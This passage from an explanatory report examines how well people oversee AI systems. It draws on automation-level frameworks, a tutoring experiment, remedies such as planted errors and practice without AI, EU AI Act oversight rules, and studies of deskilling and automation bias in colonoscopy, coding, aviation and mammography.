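The view has its roots in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The standard classification comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divide a task into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A designer can automate each step to a different degree. For the choice of what to do, they use a ten-level scale from the 1970s:

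| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 to 4 | Suggests all the options (2), a few (3) or one (4) |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or if it sees fit (9) |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

A coding agent that asks permission for each command works at level 5. The colonoscopy device in the Veterans study automates much of the analysis, but the doctor decides what to remove and removes it. Calling both "AI with a human in the loop" hides this difference.

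Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging a design first by its effects on the person, including workload, situation awareness and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. For air traffic control, they favoured heavily automating the gathering and analysis of information, and automating risky decisions much less. This division is harder to apply to language models. A model that summarises a patient's record gathers and analyses information, but it also selects what to leave out, which may settle the decision before the doctor reads the summary.

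It is also unclear how well the classification predicts what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning, human factors researchers who study automation, agree with one of their critics that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where their predictions are often wrong. They also agree that the results depend on more than how a person processes information. This supports the third view's emphasis on staffing, but it also means that a designer can't choose a safe level of automation from the classification alone.

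### The chatbot and the tutor

The best evidence that design matters comes from a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 maths students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

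The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had their notes and textbook. A second had a chatbot based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with instructions to help the student solve the problem. A third had the same model set up as a tutor, with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The tutor's prompt also included the correct answer and a list of common mistakes, which the teachers had written.

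An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimates behind these scores, as percentages of the available marks:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores roughly unchanged.

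The students seem to have copied the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, without learning much from them. Their most common request was simply for the answer. It is less likely that the chatbot taught them wrong methods. It got only 51% of the practice problems right, but when its reasoning on a practice problem tended to be wrong, its users did no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. The students also checked its work badly. Its arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high school students should be able to catch bad arithmetic. They learned less than students without AI, but on average they thought they had learned as much.

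The experiment shows that the same model can do harm in one form and little or none in another. It doesn't show which change made the difference, because the tutor both had the answer and withheld it. It also doesn't show that the tutor was harmless, since the margin of error on its exam result runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%. The exam tested whether students could solve problems, not whether they could spot an AI's mistakes. A teenager learning algebra is a reasonable stand-in for a trainee, so the result bears mainly on never-skilling and less on experienced workers, such as a radiologist with twenty years' experience.

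Withholding the answer may not be the only way to protect learning. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, contrasts the experiment with a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant and kept some of the gain when it was down. Tsipursky guesses, though neither study tested this, that the agents learned because they could revise a suggestion and see how the customer reacted, while a student who copies a solution gets no such feedback.

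More recent work in education fits the general pattern. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring could help students manage their own learning when it withheld answers and made them reflect on their strategy. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of growing evidence that students use generative AI to skip the effort that produces learning. If so, students may use AI in the harmful way by default.

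### What trials found about the remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures to protect oversight, some for the companies that build agents and some for the employers that use them. The evidence for these measures is uneven, and much of it comes from short laboratory tasks.

One design has the overseer record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, because people who see a suggestion first tend to drift towards it. An experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, tested this design and two related ones, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But the participants were online workers doing a nutrition task, and the study didn't test whether the benefit lasts for months in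 a real job.

A recorded first verdict also lets an employer work out how often the person misses defects when working alone, and how far those misses overlap with the AI's. These are p₂ and r in the formula for what gets past two checkers. An employer who sees only the final joint decisions can't separate them.

An agent can deliberately add friction by asking its user what evidence would change their mind, or by refusing to take a consequential step until the user has verified something specific. The best trial of friction, broadly defined, is that of the guided tutor, which made students show their work before it would help. No comparable trial seems to show that such questions help developers catch more of a coding agent's mistakes. They may not, because permission requests are also a form of friction, and developers learn to click through those.

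Mitchell and colleagues therefore want fewer interruptions as well as better ones. A developer can set limits in advance on what the agent may do, use software for checks that need no judgement, and review finished changes in batches. Tomašev and colleagues would have the agent itself start some of the interruptions, by asking a person to confirm a permitted request when it detects that the request is ambiguous in context.

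Overseers can rotate between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. Participants watched an automated engine display while handling other tasks, and missed many of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they caught more failures than people who had only watched. This is encouraging for such a small change, but it concerns attention within a single experiment, and ten minutes of manual work won't necessarily preserve a skill that takes years to acquire.

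Aviation has gone furthest in scheduling practice without automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, because it worried that constant use of automatic systems would weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. The alert was advisory, but separate US rules require airlines to include hand-flown exercises in simulator training, such as flying without a reliable airspeed reading.

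Pilots can practise rare failures in a simulator without endangering anyone, and a radiology department could do something similar with old scans whose outcomes it knows. But airlines adopted manual practice more because of accidents and expert judgement than because of trials. No trial seems to have had some professionals keep practising without AI while others didn't, then compared how many AI errors each group caught. Such a trial would test the third view more directly than the evidence in this section.

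An employer can insert known mistakes into the AI's output and see whether the overseer catches them. Airports already test screeners this way. Software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

Managers can learn very little from one missed error, though. If an overseer misses 20% of defects, a test with 20 planted errors estimates that rate with a margin of roughly 18 percentage points either way. With 100 errors, the margin is still about 8 points. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the AI makes. An overseer who catches every planted decimal error might still miss the AI's plausible but wrong diagnosis. Even so, planting errors is the only measure on the list that directly estimates the overseer's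 miss rate, the number that matters most. It may also help overseers stay alert by making errors less rare, although there is little evidence that this carries over to cases unlike those in the test.

Employers can also use warning signs that are easier to track, such as review times that fall while approvals stay constant. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is workplace surveillance and that people can game it. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals are flagged can leave the review window open while doing something else.

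They advise combining several measures, because each acts on a different part of the problem. This seems sensible, but nobody appears to have tested a full package in a workplace. The third view therefore has a stronger case that design can matter than that an employer should choose any particular design.

### What EU law requires of overseers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants and AI safety components in some medical devices. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Another article requires employers to assign oversight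 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The duties in Article 14 cover much of what a designer would need to think about, but they apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and none sets a standard for how well the overseer performs. An employer can tell staff about automation bias without finding out how many errors they miss. The article doesn't require testing overseers with planted errors or giving them regular practice without the AI.

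The EU AI Act bars anyone from acting on a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule adds a second human check, but two people who each start from the machine's proposed match can still make the same mistake.

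None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. Article 14 now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

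The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, which set out how companies can comply. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

### Who pays for the friction

Most of these measures take time, and a firm that skips them can undercut one that doesn't. In the Turkish experiment, for example, students spent 13% longer with the guided tutor than with the unrestricted chatbot.

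Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose an AI makes one error in 100 cases, and recording a verdict before seeing the AI's answer takes the overseer an extra minute per case. If this cuts the overseer's miss rate from 30% to 20%, then over 1,000 cases the overseer catches eight of the ten errors instead of seven. The employer pays for nearly 17 more hours of work to catch one more error. That is worthwhile if the error is a missed tumour, but not if it is a mislabelled chart. But the patient bears most of the harm from a missed tumour while the hospital pays for the 17 hours, so the hospital may cut even a worthwhile check to save money.

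User preferences also discourage safer designs. Buçinca's participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that this is a problem for their proposals. A developer choosing between two equally capable agents will probably choose the one that interrupts less. If the other agent's maker measures success by user retention, it will learn to remove the interruptions.

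One reasonable reply is that some of the measures, including batch review and automatic checks, save time, and an employer can use the slow ones only where an error would be serious or hard to reverse. Another is that a regulator can require the same measures of every employer. When all airlines in a country must run simulator exercises, running them doesn't put any airline at a disadvantage to its domestic rivals.

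But regulators also face pressure to reduce costs. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that talk of "simplification" and "burden reduction" surrounded the EU's amendment, as did the wish to protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly provided more time without fixing this. Anyone who wants the Act to require practice or planted errors will have to answer that complaint.

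The third view comes closest to the pessimistic one here. Supporters of both can agree that a guided tutor is better for learning than an unrestricted chatbot, but disagree about which one people will use. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and a staff member made sure that students didn't open any other website. A student at home who gets a hint from the tutor can ask another chatbot for the answer.

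## Whether people lose the skills they need to check AI

All three views depend on whether working with AI does in fact make people worse at checking it. The evidence is hard to interpret because the same drop in performance can have several causes. Suppose a doctor who has used polyp detection software for a year finds fewer polyps on a day without it. The doctor may have lost the skill of recognising them. Or the doctor may still have the skill but look less carefully, having got used to waiting for the software to flag something. If the doctor is a trainee, they may never have learned the skill.

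Losing the ability to spot an AI's errors is different from losing the ability to do the task without it. A doctor can be good at finding polyps alone and still overlook the ones the software fails to highlight. An employer needs to know which problem has occurred, because the remedies differ. Carelessness may wear off in a morning, but a lost skill takes practice to recover, and a skill that someone never learned has to be taught.

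### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI can make experts worse comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced polyp detection software as part of a trial that switched it on or off automatically by date. The study compares examinations from the three months before the software arrived with examinations on its "off" days in the three months afterwards. It leaves out each centre's first 100 examinations after the software arrived, to allow time for doctors to get used to it.

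In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Miss rates can't be calculated from these detection rates alone, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor overlooked. But if 40% of patients had an adenoma, the doctors failed to find any in 29% of those patients before the change and 44% after. The overlooked adenomas were probably mostly minor. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, as often per examination after the change as before it, and they found six cancers before and eight after.

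In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important. Shorter inspections would suggest that workload contributed to the fall, although doctors who had come to rely on the software might hurry too.

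The patients changed as well. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas, but a drop in median age from 62 to 59 should have lowered it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination, so some differences between the groups probably remain.

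The fall was also uneven, at 12 points in the centre with the highest starting rate and less in the centres that started low. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern, since more ordinary results tend to follow an unusually good few months. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so a few individuals may account for the result.

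Even with the software running, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%), compared with 28.4% before they had it, though this difference could be chance. The doctors may have got so much worse that the AI could not make up for it. Alternatively, different patients or a heavier workload may have lowered detection both with and without the software, with the software recovering part of the loss. We can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right.

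Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made doctors worse at examinations without it. That effect can't explain the gain in the Veterans study, because the comparison facilities had no AI devices.

Even if AI caused the fall, doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that a doctor with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software was marking polyps. A doctor who picks up that habit while using AI may keep it when working without AI.

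Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, propose a more benign explanation, "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting polyps less but pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. They think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reply that their study is "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials. They also agree with another letter that the loss could be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which take more effort to detect and which the study did not count. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, similarly calls the result an early signal that doesn't show a lasting loss.

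### Two studies that found no deskilling

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for much longer, from January 2021 to December 2023, and found no decline. Half of the centre's examination rooms had the detection software, and the centre divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The analysis compared 2,356 patients from the rooms with the software with 2,356 similar patients from the other rooms. Even in the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved over time, while those who had started below 25% neither improved nor declined.

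This is reassuring, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so it can't show how much the participants would have improved without it. Gains from three years of ordinary experience could hide some deskilling. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also notes that some of the software's developers were on the research team and that no beginners took part.

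Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the same data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without the software and 16 in the group with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that these numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the software was unlikely to affect whether doctors saw them. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. That is plausible, but if the matching missed a difference that large, the reassuring result about detection rates is also less reliable.

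A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after AI was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, it went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

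The trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
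|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | 19, all experienced | For 3 months before AI, then for 3 months on days when the software was off | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | One centre, no beginners | In rooms without AI, over 3 years | Did not decline, and better detectors improved |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | 13, including 7 less experienced | Before AI, then after its removal | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

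The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days when researchers measured their work without it, so any habit of relying on it would show up in the results. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, which gave them time to break the habit. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may therefore be temporary, which would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI, apparently without getting worse, so timing can't fully explain the different results.

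Neither the Polish nor the Japanese study tested doctors who always had AI. Even after the software arrived, the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without it. A hospital that leaves it on every day would give its doctors much less practice working without it, and these studies don't show how that would affect their skills over ten years.

### Engineers who learned with an AI assistant

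The colonoscopy studies mostly covered people who already had the skill. In a randomised trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) tested people who were still learning one. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had programmed in Python every week for at least a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. Everyone completed two coding tasks with Trio and could search the web and read instructions, but only half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just used.

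The engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%. The AI group did worst on questions that asked them to diagnose errors in code. On average, they learned less and didn't finish significantly faster. Anthropic sells AI models that write code, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

How engineers used the AI assistant seems to have affected their scores. According to InfoQ (2026), those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose their own approach, and those who asked conceptual questions may already have been more curious or more able.

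This is evidence of never-skilling rather than deskilling, because nobody in the trial had known Trio before. It is also relevant to safety, since diagnosing errors in code is a large part of checking an AI's work. However, a gap after one session may close on the next project. Engineers debugging at work can also usually ask an AI for help, and the trial didn't test whether an engineer with that help would catch fewer errors.

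Ordinary work with AI may also give engineers fewer chances to learn to diagnose errors. The survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reports that engineers use the debugger less, read less documentation and break problems into parts less often when they work with AI. Asking an AI to explain a library could replace some of the reading, but engineers get little practice at finding faults if they never trace them through a program.

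AI can also improve what people can do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a supervised experiment with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. But in another experiment, with 120 people, those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied conventionally.

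Something similar seems to happen outside experiments. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao looked for signs of AI help in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. These signs predicted smaller gains in skill among people who seemed to use AI instead of practising, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside practice. The study can't show that AI use caused the smaller gains, because people chose how to use AI and Yao inferred that use from their records.

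In medicine, nobody seems to have established how AI affects trainees' later ability to work without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It names their later performance without AI as the priority for research. The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors are somewhat reassuring, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

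A beginner could also learn the wrong thing from an AI's mistakes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this mis-skilling and warns that it can happen at any stage of a career. The Turkish students seem to have mostly avoided this, perhaps because they learned so little from the chatbot.

### Giving up sooner

Some declines appear within minutes, which is too fast for forgetting. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants in total. Half or slightly more of the participants had an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 while working through a series of problems. The assistant already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.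 Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their score.

| Last three problems, without AI | Solved after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with better controls | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The true gap is probably smaller than the one measured in the first experiment. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available and used that score to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

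In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, while those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so the difference doesn't prove that asking for hints protected them.

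People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, but those who copied answers missed some practice, and some of them seem to have stopped trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. An overseer with the same reaction might abandon a tedious check halfway through. But these participants faced no penalty for quitting, while a radiologist who skips a difficult scan could harm a patient and lose their job. Professionals may therefore give up less readily than the participants did.

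### After years with a tool

Long-term use offers a better test of lost skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. After losing the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system wasn't AI, and people who have forgotten how to do a task may still notice when someone else does it wrong. Still, this looks more like real forgetting than the Polish result, because the accountants had gone so long without practice.

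Tsipursky contrasts the Turkish students with customer support agents, who kept some of their improvement when their AI assistant was down. An outage is a useful test because the agents can't choose when it happens. Tsipursky guesses that the agents learned by revising the assistant's suggestions. That would also explain why they differed from the accountants, since accounting software can produce a result without showing the steps. But getting better at solving customers' problems may not have made the agents better at noticing when a suggestion was wrong, and an outage doesn't show what they would remember after a year without the assistant.

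### Whether the skill comes back

Of these studies, the Norwegian trial comes closest to testing whether professionals recover their skills. It found no lasting loss after the AI was removed. But it didn't measure the doctors' unaided performance during the period when they had AI, so they may never have got worse, and the trial can't show that anyone recovered.

Reduced effort should be the easiest problem to reverse. In the flight-simulation experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so their study doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

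An accountant who has forgotten a procedure can probably relearn it faster than a beginner could, but none of these studies measured how long relearning takes. Someone who never learned it needs the full training, which may be hard to arrange once the last people who can do the job by hand have retired. A firm whose experts are rusty therefore has more options than one that has spent fifteen years hiring people who never worked without AI.

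### A study that would settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in different periods. This lets researchers compare each doctor with themselves, but a habit or loss of skill from the AI period can carry over into the next one. A better way to measure lasting deskilling would be to assign doctors at random, for at least two years, to work without AI, always with it, or with it four days a week. Health systems that can't afford the software everywhere at once could allocate it by lottery, as the Veterans Health Administration did.

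Every few months, all the doctors would watch the same recorded colonoscopies, in which the researchers know where the polyps are. Differences between patients wouldn't affect the comparison, and the researchers could measure the miss rate directly. The doctors would watch some recordings without the software and others with its marks, leaving some real polyps unmarked to test whether the doctors can catch the AI's errors. Tracking eye movements and inspection times would help separate a lack of skill from a lack of effort. Paying for correct answers in some sessions would also help, because a reward can make doctors try harder but can't quickly restore a forgotten skill.

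The researchers would then remove the AI and test everyone again after a day, a month and six months. Scores that recovered overnight would suggest that people had only been in the habit of relying on the AI, while scores that recovered only with practice would suggest that they had lost skill. The researchers would also need to follow a separate group of trainees from no experience until they worked independently. The software would probably have changed by then, which is one reason such studies are unattractive.

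The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in real examinations, it would need about 820 examinations per group if the examinations were independent, and about 3,400 for a fall half that size. The true numbers would be higher because examinations by the same doctor resemble each other, so recruiting more doctors would help more than recording more examinations by each one.

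*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* proposes linking consenting people's records of language model use to tests of what they can do alone. The study would randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the person's own attempt. To be useful for safety, it would also have to test whether people notice wrong answers. If people got worse at working alone but kept catching the AI's errors, much of the deskilling would matter little for oversight. If only people who never practised without AI caught fewer errors, a weekly day without it might be worthwhile.

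## Whether skilled people still notice AI errors

A radiologist who is as good as ever at spotting tumours can still miss one because the software marked nothing. This is an error of omission, in which the person overlooks a problem that the machine also missed. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice, for example by recalling a healthy woman for more tests because of a spurious mark. Automation bias can cause both kinds of error without any loss of skill. The overseer can check a specific piece of wrong advice, but guarding against omissions requires searching the whole image as if the software weren't there.

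### The flight-simulator experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA in the 1990s, ran the classic experiments. In one that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that prompted them to act. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, gave no prompt six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map could not.

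| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which it gave no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the total) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. They still did better overall, because the aid helped more on the 88 events it handled correctly than it hurt on the 12 it didn't. In a real cockpit, whether the aid helped overall would depend on which events it got wrong.

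A second experiment, with 144 students, tested possible remedies. Working in pairs made no difference, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction didn't help either. Students who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, instead of 3.8, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

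Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also studied airline crews' automation errors in *Automation Bias*. They found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although pilots who felt accountable checked more.

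### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the best-known medical experiment (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten ratings were right, which helped build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

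| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice, because it also includes the benefit of good advice. Sánchez also points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures don't show how radiologists respond to a real product.

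In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how readers responded to real mistakes made by a real AI product. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme examined 60 mammograms without the software, then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, where a human check matters most, the readers' median miss rate rose from 29% without the software to 61% with it.

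Automation bias may not be the whole explanation. The readers also correctly cleared more of the software's false alarms, 39% instead of 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that the software marked in three places, where the number of readers who wanted a recall still fell from six to two. Readers who had become more reluctant to recall anyone would show both changes. In eye tracking, readers made only about 6% fewer fixations per second on the cancers the software missed, so they may have looked almost as much as before but judged what they saw differently.

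AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms with advice from a real AI. An Italian team led by Filippo Pesapane had secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered advice in 36% of cases. When they made their own judgement first, they still changed it to match the wrong advice in 34%. This suggests that recording a judgement first may not solve the problem, though six readers are too few to rule out a larger benefit.

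*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

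The score averages all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, which suggests an even larger effect on those who did. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

### Professionals who caught the errors

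Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that found none. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker bias or none. The NHS mammogram readers, who were also experts, are an exception.

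Motivation and time seem to affect whether people catch AI errors, so a conscientious expert with enough time may do much better than a hurried one using the same software. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point military cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology professionals relied more on AI advice under time pressure, and that those with more experience relied on it less.

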